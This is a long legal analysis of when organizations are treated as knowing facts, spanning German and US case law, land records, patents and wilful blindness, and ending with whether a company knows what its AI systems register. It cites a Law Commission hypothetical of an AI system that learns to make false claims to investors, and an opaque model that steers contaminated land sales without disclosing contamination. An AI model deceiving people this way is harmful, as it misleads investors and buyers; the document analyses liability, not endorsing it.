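On 15 February 1994, a police car hit a man outside a police station in eastern Germany. The police driver was entirely at fault. The man's statutory accident insurer paid for his treatment and could recover the money from the state, but only if it sued within three years of learning of the injury and who was responsible for it. The insurer's benefits department knew both by the spring of 1994. An internal order gave it six months to forward such files to the recourse department, which pursued claims against third parties. The file arrived on 8 April 1997, and the insurer sued in March 1998.

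HVBG's *Verjährung der Regressansprüche einer BG nach Maßgabe ihr zuzurechnender Kenntnis ihrer Mitarbeiter* (2000), a bulletin from the federation of these insurers, reproduces the resulting judgment (III ZR 198/99). The appeal court had dismissed the claim as too late, reasoning that the benefits department helped to prepare such claims by deciding which files to forward. The Federal Court of Justice let the claim proceed. It held that only the knowledge of staff with their own responsibility for pursuing or preparing the claim could start the limitation period. The benefits department's job was to decide what the insurer owed the injured man. It came across evidence against third parties only incidentally, and it had no power to decide whether to sue.

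The insurer forwarded the file more than two years later than its own rule required, but the court did not hold this against it. The court asked who was in charge of the claim. Under the 1996 reasoning, it would have asked whether the benefits department could see that the file mattered to the recourse department, which it plainly could, because the internal order said so. Who is in charge of a claim can change the outcome. In a 1994 decision, what a health insurer's auditors knew did count as the insurer's knowledge, because their job was to investigate unpaid contributions and establish the facts on which a claim would rest. The Civil Code has since changed, and the limitation period now also starts if the claimant's ignorance is due to gross negligence.

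The second case arose from an investment fund that was building apartments on the site of a former gasworks in Berlin. The authorities had listed the area as potentially contaminated since 1989. In November 1994 they gave the company behind the fund a demolition permit that required soil tests because of high pollution nearby. The fund's prospectus, issued four weeks later, did not mention the possible contamination. Builders found contaminated soil the next year, and investors sued under section 826 of the Civil Code for intentional harm contrary to good morals.

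The appeal court found for most of the investors without deciding whether the company's board had known of the suspicion. It added together what the board knew, what unnamed employees knew and what was in the company's documents. The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) set this judgment aside in *Sittenwidrige Schädigung bei der Beteiligung an einer Fondsgesellschaft* (2016) (VI ZR 536/15). It agreed that the prospectus should have disclosed the suspected contamination. But a claim under section 826 requires morally reprehensible conduct, and a court cannot construct a deliberate deception by piecing together employees' knowledge.

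The court's second reason concerned intent. To intend harm, or knowingly accept it, a person must know the facts that make it likely. If those facts are spread among several people, perhaps none of them accepted the harm. The court saw evidence of what people in the company knew, but not of what they wanted. It sent the case back for findings on what the board member responsible, or another senior representative, personally knew and intended. A Bavarian court later used the same reasoning to dismiss a car buyer's claim against Audi over diesel emissions.

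Tatel and the English judges in *Armstrong v Strain* had reached much the same conclusion about dishonesty. The Bundesgerichtshof's position differs slightly. It noted that fraudulent concealment in a contract does not require moral condemnation, so imputed knowledge can be enough. A German company may therefore lose a contract case for "fraudulently" concealing a defect even if nobody in it set out to deceive the buyer. The court left open whether the duty to organize knowledge applies to wrongs outside contract.

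### The preservation order under the German test

German civil procedure has no close equivalent of an American preservation order, but the three-part test still shows where the pump manufacturer went wrong when its AI agent deleted the two departed engineers' mailboxes.

The legal department met the first requirement because it recorded the order in its case-management system and kept the record while the dispute continued. It failed the second by sending copies only to the three engineers who remained. It knew the other two had left and could not look after their own mail, and it should have realized that whoever ran the mail system needed to know about the order.

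It is less clear whether the company also failed to look up the order. The IT manager had never heard of the dispute, and the retention policy allowed the deletion. But the manager was about to have forty mailboxes permanently deleted, and could have found out with one message to the legal department whether any had to be kept. If the company often faces lawsuits, a court might well think the manager had reason enough to ask. That conclusion would be harder to support if the company had never issued such an order before.

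The failure to pass on the order would be enough for a German court to treat the company as knowing about it when the mailboxes were deleted. American law reaches the same result more directly, by imputing the general counsel's knowledge to the company. The German test has the advantage of identifying where the information stopped, but it would not give the customer a separate claim for poor communication. Of these two facts, the general counsel knew only about the order and the IT manager only about the deletion. Under the 2016 decision, a court could not combine their knowledge into an intention to cause harm.

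The test does not cover the step from an employee to an AI agent. Suppose the legal department had sent the order to the IT manager, who read it in March but forgot to mention it to the agent in June. The company would have stored the information and passed it to the responsible person, yet the agent would still have deleted the same forty mailboxes. The German judges were thinking of information that moves between employees and had no reason to consider a further step to a machine.

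### Prosecutors and their witnesses

American criminal law comes closer to imposing a duty to pass information on. Since *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Constitution has required prosecutors to disclose evidence that favors the defendant if it could affect the outcome. This includes evidence that casts doubt on a prosecution witness, such as a promise of leniency. In a large office, a colleague may have made the promise, and a prosecutor cannot disclose it without knowing about it.

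That happened in *Giglio v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1972. A bank teller, Robert Taliento, was the only witness who linked John Giglio to a scheme to cash forged money orders. The prosecutor who took the case to the grand jury had promised Taliento that he would not face charges if he testified. A different prosecutor, who did not know of the promise, handled the trial and told the jury that there had been none. Giglio's lawyers learned of the promise while his appeal was pending.

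The Court ordered a new trial. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the prosecutor's office is an entity and that a promise by one of its attorneys counts as a promise by the government, citing the Restatement's imputation rule. It did not matter whether the first prosecutor had authority to make the promise, or whether the failure to disclose it was deliberate. Burger recognized that this might burden large offices but thought they could set up procedures to get the relevant information on each case to every lawyer who dealt with it. This decision comes closer than any other American decision discussed here to a rule that an organization must inform the person who acts for it.

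*Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) extended the reasoning to the police. A Louisiana jury had sentenced Curtis Kyles to death for murdering a woman in a supermarket parking lot. The police had not passed on evidence that would have helped him, including early eyewitness descriptions that did not fit him well, inconsistent statements by the informant who had accused him, and a list of cars in the lot after the murder that did not include his. Louisiana argued that courts should be more lenient when only the police had known of the evidence. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to four. Justice Souter wrote that a prosecutor has a duty to learn of any favorable evidence known to others acting for the government in the case. Otherwise the police would in effect decide what the defense saw. The state dropped the charges after three more trials ended without a verdict.

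The prosecution owes this duty to the defendant. *Giglio* resembles the German duty to pass information on, and *Kyles* resembles the duty to look it up, except that a prosecutor must ask in every prosecution, even without a specific reason. The duty covers only the people working on the case, so it generally doesn't reach an agency with no part in it. The defendant must also show a reasonable probability that disclosure would have changed the result.

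If the prosecution fails to disclose evidence because information was not shared within the office, the usual remedy is a new trial, even if everyone acted in good faith. Compensation is much harder to get. In *Van de Kamp v. Goldstein* (2009), a man who had spent 24 years in prison sued the heads of the Los Angeles prosecutor's office. He argued that they should have created a system for sharing information about jailhouse informants, one of whom had testified against him. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they were immune from such a claim. Two years later, in *Connick v. Thompson*, the Court set aside a $14 million award against a New Orleans prosecutor's office because a single disclosure violation did not show that the office had been deliberately indifferent to the need to train its lawyers.

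### Directors and their reporting systems

Company directors must set up a system to detect wrongdoing. The leading cases come from Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. In 1963 the state's Supreme Court held that directors did not have to install such a system unless they had reason to suspect wrongdoing. Chancellor William Allen read that decision narrowly in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million to resolve claims that it had rewarded doctors for referring patients to it. Its shareholders wanted the directors to reimburse the company.

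Allen approved a settlement, although he thought the shareholders' case was weak. He reasoned that a board cannot keep itself properly informed unless information reaches it, so directors must try in good faith to make sure that the company has a reporting system they consider adequate. They can use their business judgment to decide how elaborate it should be. They are liable only for a sustained or systematic failure, such as making no attempt to ensure that a reasonable system exists. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and added that directors are also liable if they set up a system and then consciously fail to monitor it.

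For years, shareholders almost never got past the first stage of such a case, but they did in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with the bacterium listeria. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce. According to the shareholder's complaint, managers had received a series of positive tests, but the minutes contained no sign that they had told the board. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no procedure that required managers to report on it.

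The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. Blue Bell's directors pointed out that the company had safety manuals and that government inspectors visited its plants. Chief Justice Strine answered that these did not show that the board itself had tried to stay informed about the most important risk in a business that made only food. Since 2023, the Delaware courts have recognized that senior officers also have oversight duties, including reporting serious warning signs in their own areas to their superiors or the board.

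Directors owe this duty to the company, and shareholders usually enforce it by suing on the company's behalf. It applies as soon as a person becomes a director, even without a warning sign, and is most demanding for risks central to the business. A director who breaches it may personally have to compensate the company. This is a heavier sanction than losing a defense, but it requires bad faith, which a failure to pass on one message will rarely prove.

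The pump manufacturer's directors would face little risk of liability, since the company had lawyers who issued preservation orders and software that recorded them. A *Caremark* system also carries news of problems up to the board, while the German rule requires information to reach whichever colleague needs it. Even if the system worked perfectly and the board learned that two mailboxes were gone, the IT manager would still not have known in June that the company had to keep them.

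## When is an organization treated as knowing what it could have found out?

In most of the cases so far, somebody in the organization knew the fact or had once known it. Under constructive notice, a court can treat a buyer, a bank or a company as knowing something that nobody there ever learned, because a reasonable search or inquiry would have revealed it. The old trucking decisions came close to this when they held that a company knew of violations it had the means to detect, but they did not settle how hard a company has to look. Judges in land and patent disputes have had to be more exact, because the ownership of a house or the validity of a patent can depend on whether searching one office or library would have turned up a document.

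### Searching the land records

American counties keep public copies of deeds, mortgages and other documents that affect land. A deed is valid between seller and buyer even if nobody records it. Cathell (2005) explained in *Greenpoint v. Schlossberg*, a decision of Maryland's highest court, that recording protects everyone else, because an owner could otherwise sell or mortgage the same land to several people in turn. Later buyers generally take the land subject to whatever is properly on record, whether or not they checked it.

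A title searcher reads only part of the record. The searcher works backward through the previous owners to build the chain of title, then looks up each owner's name in an alphabetical index to see whether that person sold or mortgaged the land to anyone else while owning it.

This method cannot find every recorded deed. Suppose Adams sells a field to Baker, who never records the deed. Baker sells the field to Clark, who does record. Adams then dishonestly sells the same field to Davis. Davis searches under Adams's name and finds nothing, because the only deed on record came from Baker, whom Davis has never heard of. Clark's deed is on public record, but most American courts would hold that Davis had no notice of it. New Jersey's Supreme Court held in 1979 that a recorded document binds a later buyer only if a reasonable search of the chain of title would discover it, although the state's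 recording statute appears to go further.

### When the clerk indexes a deed wrongly

A later buyer can also miss a deed because a clerk entered it under the wrong name. Either the buyer or the person who recorded the deed must then bear the loss, though neither has been dishonest. In *Barney v. McCarty* (1864), the Iowa Supreme Court complained of a "most perplexing conflict of authority" over which of them should, and American courts have never fully resolved it.

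In *Howard Sav. Bank v. Brunson*, Margolis (1990) decided for the later buyer. Howard Savings Bank had lent Burl Brunson $50,000 against a property in Newark, New Jersey, and recorded its mortgage in May 1986, but the mortgage did not appear properly in the index until February 1988. Meanwhile, Brunson sold the property to a couple, who borrowed against it from another lender, and a title search did not find Howard's mortgage. Howard relied on an 1885 decision that the index was not part of the record, which Margolis declined to follow. In 1885, New Jersey had no statute requiring a mortgage index, and there were so few entries that a searcher could leaf through the books. By 1990, each county had thousands of record books, and a single mortgage book had at least 1,000 pages. Since every searcher now relied on the index, Margolis treated it as part of the record and held that the couple and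 their lender had no notice of Howard's mortgage.

Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled against the later buyer, a bank, in *First Citizens National Bank v. Sherwood* (Cappy, 2005). The bank had bought land at a sheriff's sale from Turrell, who held it as trustee for a woman named Van Noy. It searched the mortgage index under Turrell and found nothing, because the clerk had entered the mortgage under Van Noy. In the court below, Beck (2003) had wanted the trial judge to decide whether the bank's search was diligent, which would depend on how accessible the county's records were, such as whether they were computerized. Cappy rejected that approach because, under the state's statute, recording an agreement gave constructive notice of it, with no exception for a faulty index. He added that a court could not refuse to apply a clear statute because it preferred a different policy.

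Justice Eakin dissented, pointing out that there would be no need to index mortgages if recording alone were enough. The legislature evidently agreed, and since 2006 a Pennsylvania document has had to be both recorded and properly indexed to give constructive notice.

Beck's approach would have made notice expand as search technology improved. Other courts have been wary of that. Law Journal Newsletters' *Real Property Law* (2011) reports a New York decision that a misindexed mortgage gave no notice. The judge rejected the argument that a computerized search by name would have found it.

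### Who should have checked the index?

The courts that protect the later buyer mostly reason from how much effort it would have taken to prevent the mistake. In *Greenpoint*, two lenders lent to Moses Karkenny against his properties without knowing that court-appointed receivers in his divorce case had filed notices in two counties claiming control of them. Clerks in both counties had indexed the notices under his wife's name. Cathell thought the receivers might have caused the error themselves, because their notice listed Karkenny where a clerk would expect the person making the claim.

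The court held, by four votes to three, that whoever files a notice must check that the clerk has indexed it correctly. To show what the opposite rule would require, Cathell imagined a buyer in Baltimore whose seller had owned the property for four years. Without a reliable index, the buyer's searcher would have to read the papers in more than 226,000 civil cases, whereas the filer needs to look up only one name. Margolis made a similar point about Howard Savings Bank, which had 21 months to look up its own mortgage and never did.

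A more recent Pennsylvania case shows that asking only whether a document was in the building can be misleading. The state's transportation department claimed it had acquired a highway easement in 1958 over land that Donald Bindas later bought. A title searcher with 33 years' experience found no record of it. After the department's lawyer told her a plan existed, she found a copy on microfilm in an unlabeled drawer at the county recorder's office. The drawers had no index. A department employee had reportedly found the plan in about five minutes.

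*Bindas v. Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, Department of Transportation* (Wecht, 2023) held that the easement was invalid. The highway statute then in force required the department to have its plan recorded in a plan book and indexed by place. If the recorder had failed to provide the book or the index, the department could have gone to court to compel the recorder to do so. The court decided whether the state had ever acquired the easement, not what Bindas should have known. An employee's five-minute search for the plan is weak evidence that a buyer could have found it, because the employee already knew there was something to find.

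### Could a skilled researcher have found it?

Patent law raises a similar question about a much larger body of documents. An inventor cannot patent something that is already available to the public. Under the statute that governed the cases below, an inventor lost the right to a patent if a "printed publication" had described the invention more than a year before the application. A document qualified if people interested and ordinarily skilled in the subject could have found it with reasonable diligence. The US patent office (USPTO) tells its examiners that they need not prove anyone actually looked at the document.

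Baldwin (1986) held in *In re Hall* that a single catalogued copy of a German doctoral thesis about an enzyme, in one university library, was accessible enough to count as a publication. The library of Freiburg University had received the thesis on November 4, 1977, and the cutoff date was February 27, 1978. The librarian could not say on which day the library had catalogued it, but estimated from the usual routine that readers could have used it by early December. Baldwin accepted the routine as evidence. In an earlier case, the court refused to count a thesis that had reached the library before the cutoff but was still uncatalogued in a private office. Only the author's three examiners could have told anyone it was there.

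Friedman (1989), in *In Re Marshall W. Cronyn*, dealt with an intermediate case. Cronyn, a chemistry professor at Reed College in Oregon, applied for a patent on a compound that might be useful against cancer. Three undergraduates had already described it in theses based on work in his laboratory. The chemistry library kept the theses on open access and indexed them in a shoebox of about 450 cards, arranged by student name. Friedman held that the theses were not accessible, because a student's name bears no relation to the subject of the thesis. Judge Mayer dissented because he thought shelving a thesis in a library open to the public, with even a crude index, was enough to make it accessible.

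Mayer had a point, since a visitor could have read all 450 cards in about an hour, and at least one title described the chemistry plainly. The majority's result makes more sense given that a chemist elsewhere had no obvious reason to visit that library. The case also shows that this test doesn't depend on actual knowledge. Cronyn must have known about the theses, but the test concerned what other researchers could find.

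In 2016 the same court applied these principles to the web in *Blue Calypso, LLC v. Groupon, Inc.* Groupon wanted to invalidate several patents on advertising by relying on a report that a graduate student had posted on a personal webpage. The court was willing to assume that the report had been online before the cutoff, but Groupon still lost on this point. It had no evidence that anyone had viewed or downloaded the report, that researchers in the field knew of the page, or that a search engine query at the time would have returned the report. The court would not presume that a search engine had indexed the page.

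Groupon also pointed to a published article by some of the same people. The court replied that one document can lead researchers to another only if it gives them a fairly definite roadmap, making them "reasonably certain to arrive at the destination". A citation would have been enough, but the article did not mention the report. An index is not always necessary either. In a 2012 decision, the court counted an article in an online publication as publicly accessible without proof that any search engine had indexed it, because people interested in electronic voting knew the publication as a leading forum.

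### When a warning sign creates a duty to ask

So far the searcher has had a standard place to look. Inquiry notice applies when someone comes across facts that would lead a reasonable person to ask questions. If they don't ask, a court treats them as knowing what a proper inquiry would have revealed. In his *Sherwood* dissent, Eakin quoted Pennsylvania decisions to this effect going back to 1889. The usual example is a buyer who finds a stranger living in the house. The buyer must ask what right the occupant has to be there, and takes the house subject to any lease the answer would have disclosed, even an unrecorded one.

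A party can rely on this rule only if there was a real warning sign and asking would have revealed the fact. If the only person who knew about the lease had died, the buyer's failure to ask would make no difference.

Courts can be demanding about the first part. Freyermuth (2013) describes *Metropolitan Nat'l Bank v. Jemal*, in which a New Jersey lender had obtained a credit report on its borrowers. The report referred to an earlier mortgage on the property in a way Freyermuth calls cryptic, "but only somewhat so". The appeals court held that this did not give the lender notice of the mortgage, even though the lender had requested the report and had it in the loan file. Bindas's opponents similarly argued that he had notice from old deeds to part of his land, which said that the state had taken most of that part for a highway and gave the sheet number of the plan. The lower courts thought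 a careful buyer would have followed this up. Wecht did not need to decide, because there was no valid easement for Bindas to have notice of.

Under English law, the more unusual and valuable a transaction is, the more a court expects the board to ask relevant questions and examine the answers critically, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *Q & A on company liability for wrongful acts of employees*.

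### Wilful blindness and unread mail

Carelessness can be enough for constructive notice, but it is not enough under statutes that require actual knowledge. Under those statutes, the main way to prove that someone knew a fact they avoided learning is to show wilful blindness, which the Supreme Court defined in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*.

SEB, a French company, held an American patent on a fryer whose outer surface stayed cool. Pentalpha, a subsidiary of Global-Tech, copied the fryer and supplied it to Sunbeam, an American competitor of SEB. SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe the patent, a claim that requires knowledge of the patent. According to Perkins Coie's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A*, the appeals court had found it enough that Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk that a patent existed. The Supreme Court rejected that test as too weak.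 Under Justice Alito's opinion in *Global-Tech Appliances* (2011), a defendant is wilfully blind only if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

Pentalpha still lost. It had chosen to copy a fryer sold overseas, knowing that an overseas model would carry no American patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check whether its own fryer would infringe any patents, but didn't tell the lawyer that it had copied SEB's. A jury could conclude that Pentalpha strongly suspected SEB's fryer was patented and arranged for the check to miss the patent.

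Alito distinguished a wilfully blind defendant from a reckless one, who knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent one, who should have known of the risk but did not (quoted in 271 Patent Blog's *Inducement to Infringe Requires "Actual Knowledge" of Patent*, 2011). The False Claims Act, which applied to the contractor SAIC, is broader because Congress expressly included reckless disregard.

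Nine years later, Alito wrote for a unanimous court on whether receiving information counts as knowing it. Under the federal law on private pension plans, a member who has "actual knowledge" that the plan's managers breached their duties must sue within three years; otherwise the limit is six. *Court Strictly Interprets "Actual Knowledge" For ERISA Limitations Period* describes how Intel argued that the shorter limit applied to Sulyma, a former employee, because the plan had disclosed its investment decisions to him more than three years before he sued. Sulyma testified that he did not remember reviewing the disclosures and had not known of the decisions.

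SCOTUSblog's *Intel Corp. Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020) reports the Court's holding that a person who received a disclosure but did not read it, or cannot recall reading it, does not necessarily have actual knowledge of the information in it. Actual knowledge means being aware of the information. If a person denies being aware, employers can still try to prove awareness from circumstantial evidence. Shnitser (2020), in *Justices unanimously side with retirement-plan participant in plain reading of "actual knowledge"*, notes that the opinion suggests using data on how members interacted with electronic disclosures. A record that Sulyma had opened a document and scrolled through it would be more persuasive than a record that Intel had sent it.

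### What makes a search reasonable

The decisions on constructive notice depend on whether a record existed, whether a searcher could find it, how burdensome the search would have been, whether anything prompted the searcher to look, and who was responsible for the index.

A record gives notice only of what it contains. In an 1874 Maryland case that Cathell recounts, a clerk copying a deed wrote that it conveyed a "fourteenth" of the land, when the original read "four-tenths". The court held that a later claimant had notice only of the fourteenth. Even an accurate record is of little use if it cannot be found, and the difficulty of finding a record is separate from the work of searching it. The shoebox at Reed College was easy to search but hard to discover, while the Baltimore court files were in an obvious place but would have taken years to read.

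Even when a record is badly indexed, warning signs or other sources can give constructive notice of it. In a 1958 New Jersey case, an official had failed to index a town's tax foreclosure under the owner's name. The court still found constructive notice because a tax search would have revealed the foreclosure and the town had announced it in the newspaper. Margolis distinguished that case from Howard's, reasoning that Brunson's buyers had no reasonable source of information except the index.

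Responsibility for the index matters most when neither party is at fault under the first four considerations. The person who files a document can usually correct a bad entry far more easily than strangers can work around it. Although a clerk makes the entry, the law gives the filer a reason to check it.

### What each test would make of the preservation order

The pump manufacturer knew about its preservation order through its general counsel, so the customer does not need constructive notice to prove that it knew. These tests bear on the narrower question of whether the IT manager, who had never heard of the dispute, should have found the order before having forty mailboxes deleted. The answer could affect how seriously a court treats the loss of the two engineers' email.

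Under the land-record approach, whether the manager had notice depends on how the legal department filed the order. If its case-management system listed orders by employee and IT staff could open it, checking forty names would have taken a few minutes, and a court could well find that the manager had notice. If the department filed the order only under the customer's name, or kept the system closed to IT, the manager was in much the same position as the couple who bought Brunson's property. Under the rule in *Sherwood*, before the legislature changed it, the manager would have had notice simply because the record existed.

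In the land cases, the person who files a deed and the person who later searches for it are usually strangers, and a court must choose between them. But here the legal department and the IT manager work for the same company. Excusing the manager because the legal department indexed the order badly would only move the blame within the company, and the customer had no control over either the department or the manager.

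The patent test would compare the manager with a reasonably diligent person in the same job. If IT managers at companies that are often sued routinely check a list of preservation orders before deleting mail, the order was accessible even without a good index, as the article on electronic voting was. Otherwise, the manager would have needed something pointing to the legal department. A line in the retention policy making deletion subject to any preservation order would probably have been a sufficient roadmap, but the policy had no such line.

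The second part of the inquiry notice rule is easy to satisfy, because the general counsel could have answered the question at once. The first part is harder, because the list of mailboxes gave only names, departure dates and sizes. The customer would have to argue that permanently deleting forty people's mail was itself reason enough to ask, which is more plausible at a company with regular lawsuits. A column headed "legal hold" would have satisfied the first part, but an unexplained code beside two of the names might not have, judging by the New Jersey credit report.

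The manager was not wilfully blind, because the manager neither suspected that there was an order nor avoided finding out. That would change if the manager had heard rumors of a lawsuit and hurried the deletion through before the legal department could object.

The manager did not have actual knowledge either. Sending the manager a copy of the order might not have changed that, because under *Sulyma* an unread message does not make its recipient aware of what it contains. But it would have made constructive notice very easy to prove, because the manager could have learned of the order by checking the inbox.

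## Does a company know what only its AI system has registered?

Suppose the customer's letter threatening to sue the pump manufacturer had gone to a general service address. The company's mail-sorting software labeled it a legal threat, saved the label in a database and filed the letter with thousands of others. Nobody opened it until July, a month after the AI agent deleted the mailboxes. Did the company know in June that a customer was threatening to sue?

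The answer may not matter much for the duty to preserve documents, because a letter in the company's own files would be strong evidence that it could foresee a lawsuit. The answer matters more where a rule requires actual knowledge. One view is that only people can know things, so the company learned of the threat in July. Another is that the software is like an employee whose knowledge the law imputes to the company, and a third is that it is part of the company's own mind.

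### Knowledge needs a human mind

The first view follows from the ordinary imputation rule. Under the Restatement, a computer program is a tool, so there is no agent whose knowledge a court could impute to the company.

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, starts from the same position. If an offense requires knowledge, the relevant person must have had it, and an AI system is not a legal person. A company is generally guilty only if a court can attribute a human's state of mind to it.

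In the United Kingdom it is a crime to make a false statement, knowingly or recklessly, to induce someone to enter into certain investment agreements. The paper gives the example of a company that lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors. The system learns that false claims about the company's products win more business, and no employee checks the messages before they go out. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company knew of a false statement, or that it was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. The Law Commission thinks both could be difficult. The employees knew that the system was writing to investors, but not what any particular message said. If the developers had tested the system well, the risk may have seemed remote. The investors would have been deceived and nobody would be guilty. The paper proposes no reform, and points out that the law already leaves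 some harms without anyone to blame.

German lawyers have had a similar argument about stored data. In 1993 the Federal Court of Justice held that an insurer knows what its databases contain about a policyholder if it has reason to look there. This may not cover the unread letter, because Linke notes that the scholar behind this idea of "file knowledge" assumed that a person had read the information before filing it. Another scholar, Fatemi, says explicitly that information stored without anyone becoming aware of it is not knowledge. Lower courts have disagreed about whether an employee knows information shown on their screen. On almost identical facts, a Frankfurt court held that the employee knew it, while a Saarbrücken court held that an employee who had overlooked it did not.

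Requiring a human mind usefully keeps actual knowledge separate from the mere chance to learn something, but it also lets a company know less by taking people out of a process. DeMott justified imputation partly on the ground that a principal could otherwise arrange to stay ignorant of bad news, and automation makes that easier. The doctrine of wilful blindness would not solve this problem, because a company that automates its mailroom to save money has not deliberately avoided a fact it suspects.

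### Treating the system like an employee

Samir Chopra and Laurence White proposed in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that courts should treat a company as knowing what its software agents know. They say a program knows something, roughly, if the information is true, the program acquired it by a reliable process, and the program can readily retrieve it and use it to do its job. They had earlier applied this reasoning to Google's scanning of email, arguing that if software reads messages and acts on their contents, the company cannot answer a privacy complaint merely by saying that no human has read them.

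Linke reaches a similar result by extending the German duty to organize knowledge. He sees no need for a new rule while software is only a tool that helps an employee find information, because a court can impute what the employee has read to the company. The existing law fails when the system collects and evaluates information by itself, or passes information to someone who does not notice. In those cases, Linke would impute the system's knowledge directly to the company. The system would not need legal personality, because it would only be the source of the knowledge and the company would bear the consequences.

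Under the proposal, a court would first identify the facts that the legal rule requires someone to know. It would then establish which information the system had processed and compare the two. Information that the system could have reached but did not process would not count, which distinguishes the proposal from constructive notice. Some rules also require an understanding of what the facts mean legally, which a system may never have worked out. For those rules, the court would ask whether a human employee who thought about the situation with the same information would have reached that understanding.

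Linke's main example is an application for health insurance. The insurer uses a system that checks online applications for concealed illnesses. A woman leaves out her asthma. From her other answers, the system calculates an 80 percent probability that she has undisclosed asthma and displays this on a clerk's screen beside the application. The clerk does not notice the warning and approves the policy. When the medical bills reveal the asthma, the insurer tries to get out of the contract, arguing that she deceived it or failed to disclose a relevant risk.

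Under German law the insurer cannot withdraw over an undisclosed risk that it already knew about, or claim to have been deceived about it. The clerk was careless but did not know about the asthma. Linke would still hold the insurer to the policy, because its system had registered the asthma. He would decide the same way if a technical fault had kept the warning off the screen. The insurer would also have borne the loss if a human examiner had spotted the asthma but the message had never reached the clerk.

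Letting the applicant keep her insurance even though she concealed an illness fits the purpose of the disclosure rule. The rule exists so that insurers learn about risks they cannot see for themselves, and this insurer had bought a system to look for such risks. The 80 percent figure is harder to accept, because if the system's estimates are accurate, one in five applicants with that score does not have asthma. Linke replies that people are never absolutely certain either. He accepts that a mere suspicion would not be enough, considers 80 percent sufficient, and leaves open whether anything above 50 percent would be. An insurer therefore could not tell, across a wide range of scores, whether it "knew" about an applicant's illness.

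### Risk instead of fault

It would not help the insurer in this example to argue that it had bought a good system and trained its clerk well, because fault is irrelevant under Linke's rule, just as it is with human staff. The company introduced the system and chose its supplier, while the customer has no influence over how information gets from the system to the staff. Linke also argues on economic grounds that the company can usually prevent the loss of information more cheaply than the customer can.

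Linke's rule would be stricter for machines than for people in one respect. For autonomous systems, he would drop the German limits on what an organization must pass on and look up, because judges designed those limits around human memory and effort. A company could therefore be deemed to know a minor detail that its system had processed years ago, even if a court would have excused a clerk for not passing it on. His comparison with employees doesn't support going this far, because even if a system can store and retrieve information effortlessly, somebody still has to decide which of its millions of entries deserve attention.

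Linke accepts some limits on imputation. The company and its customer could exclude it in an individually negotiated contract, but not in standard terms. Some legal rules also depend on what a particular person knows. A German employer, for example, has two weeks to dismiss someone for serious misconduct, starting when the person entitled to dismiss learns of it. Linke would not start that period merely because software had detected the misconduct. He also would not use a system's knowledge to prove intentional harm contrary to good morals, for which the Federal Court of Justice requires a guilty individual.

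### The system as part of the company's mind

The third view comes from philosophy. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. He looks up a museum's address in it and goes there. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was at that address before he opened the notebook, just as other people believe things they are not currently thinking about. They counted the notebook as part of Otto's mind because he always has it with him, consults it easily and trusts what it says.

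Diamantis applied this idea to companies in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020). He argued that the law must sometimes treat a company as knowing the information on its servers and intending the decisions of its automated systems, because companies could otherwise escape liability by moving work from employees to algorithms. Under this approach, a court asks how closely the company has integrated the software into its own thinking, and need not decide whether the software resembles an employee or can be an agent.

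That question can lead to a different answer from Linke's. An insurer that lets a system set every premium relies on it much as Otto relies on his notebook. But if the insurer's clerks routinely ignore the system's asthma warnings, those warnings hardly belong to the insurer's mind by Clark and Chalmers's criteria, because nobody consults or trusts them. The insurer would then know less because it had disregarded its own system. Linke avoids this result because he asks only what the system processed and who bore the risk that the information would go no further.

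The extended mind could also go further than Linke's proposal, because it covers intentions as well as knowledge. If a company's system had learned to mislead investors, as in the Law Commission's example, a court might find that the company itself intended to mislead them. The court would then convict the company of deliberate deception although no person had deceived anyone, which courts generally refused to do in the collective knowledge cases.

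### Knowledge that nobody can read

These theories are easiest to apply when a system produces something that a person could have read. *Verhaltens- und Wissenszurechnung beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (Hacker, 2018), an article on imputation and AI, describes a harder case, in which a company uses an AI system to decide which plots of land to develop and which to sell. The system learns from the company's past decisions. Nobody has told it which plots are contaminated, but contamination correlates with other facts in the data, such as how earlier owners used the land. The system learns this pattern and recommends selling the contaminated plots, without mentioning contamination. The company sells one under a contract that excludes liability for defects. That exclusion fails if the company fraudulently concealed the defect, so the buyer needs to show that the company knew about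 the contamination.

Hacker distinguishes between two kinds of knowledge:

- **Explicit knowledge** is the system's output, together with any reasons for it that a person can read directly from the model. Some simple models, such as decision trees, show which factors mattered most.
- **Implicit knowledge** is information that influenced the output but exists only in the model's internal connections. A second program might be able to extract it afterward. If even that is impossible, Hacker would say that the system does not know the fact at all.

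If the system had instead given each plot a contamination score, the score would have been explicit, and the company would have had to store it, pass it on and look it up before a sale. Hacker would generally impute explicit knowledge, except for details whose importance nobody could have seen. For example, the company might find that a model relied heavily on the number of trees on a plot, but a seller could not tell from this that the soil was contaminated.

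Hacker compares implicit knowledge to what a person has absorbed unconsciously, which nobody expects an employee to write down. Imputing all of it would treat companies as knowing facts that no human employee could have discovered. But if courts never imputed it, a company could benefit from a fact hidden in an opaque model and leave the buyer with the loss. He therefore proposes to impute implicit knowledge only when the company has deliberately shut its eyes. This includes a company that already suspects a site is contaminated, perhaps because a chemical plant stood there for decades, and uses an opaque model instead of investigating. It also includes a company whose results should have made it suspicious, such as a lender that notices its system keeps offering complicated credit cards with hidden costs to people in poor neighborhoods.

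Linke rejects even these exceptions. He points out that both depend on what people at the company suspected or should have noticed, so they concern human knowledge, not the system's. He also doubts that suspicion amounts to shutting one's eyes, which in German law means ignoring something one could have learned with almost no cost or effort. Extracting facts from an opaque model was neither cheap nor reliable when he wrote.

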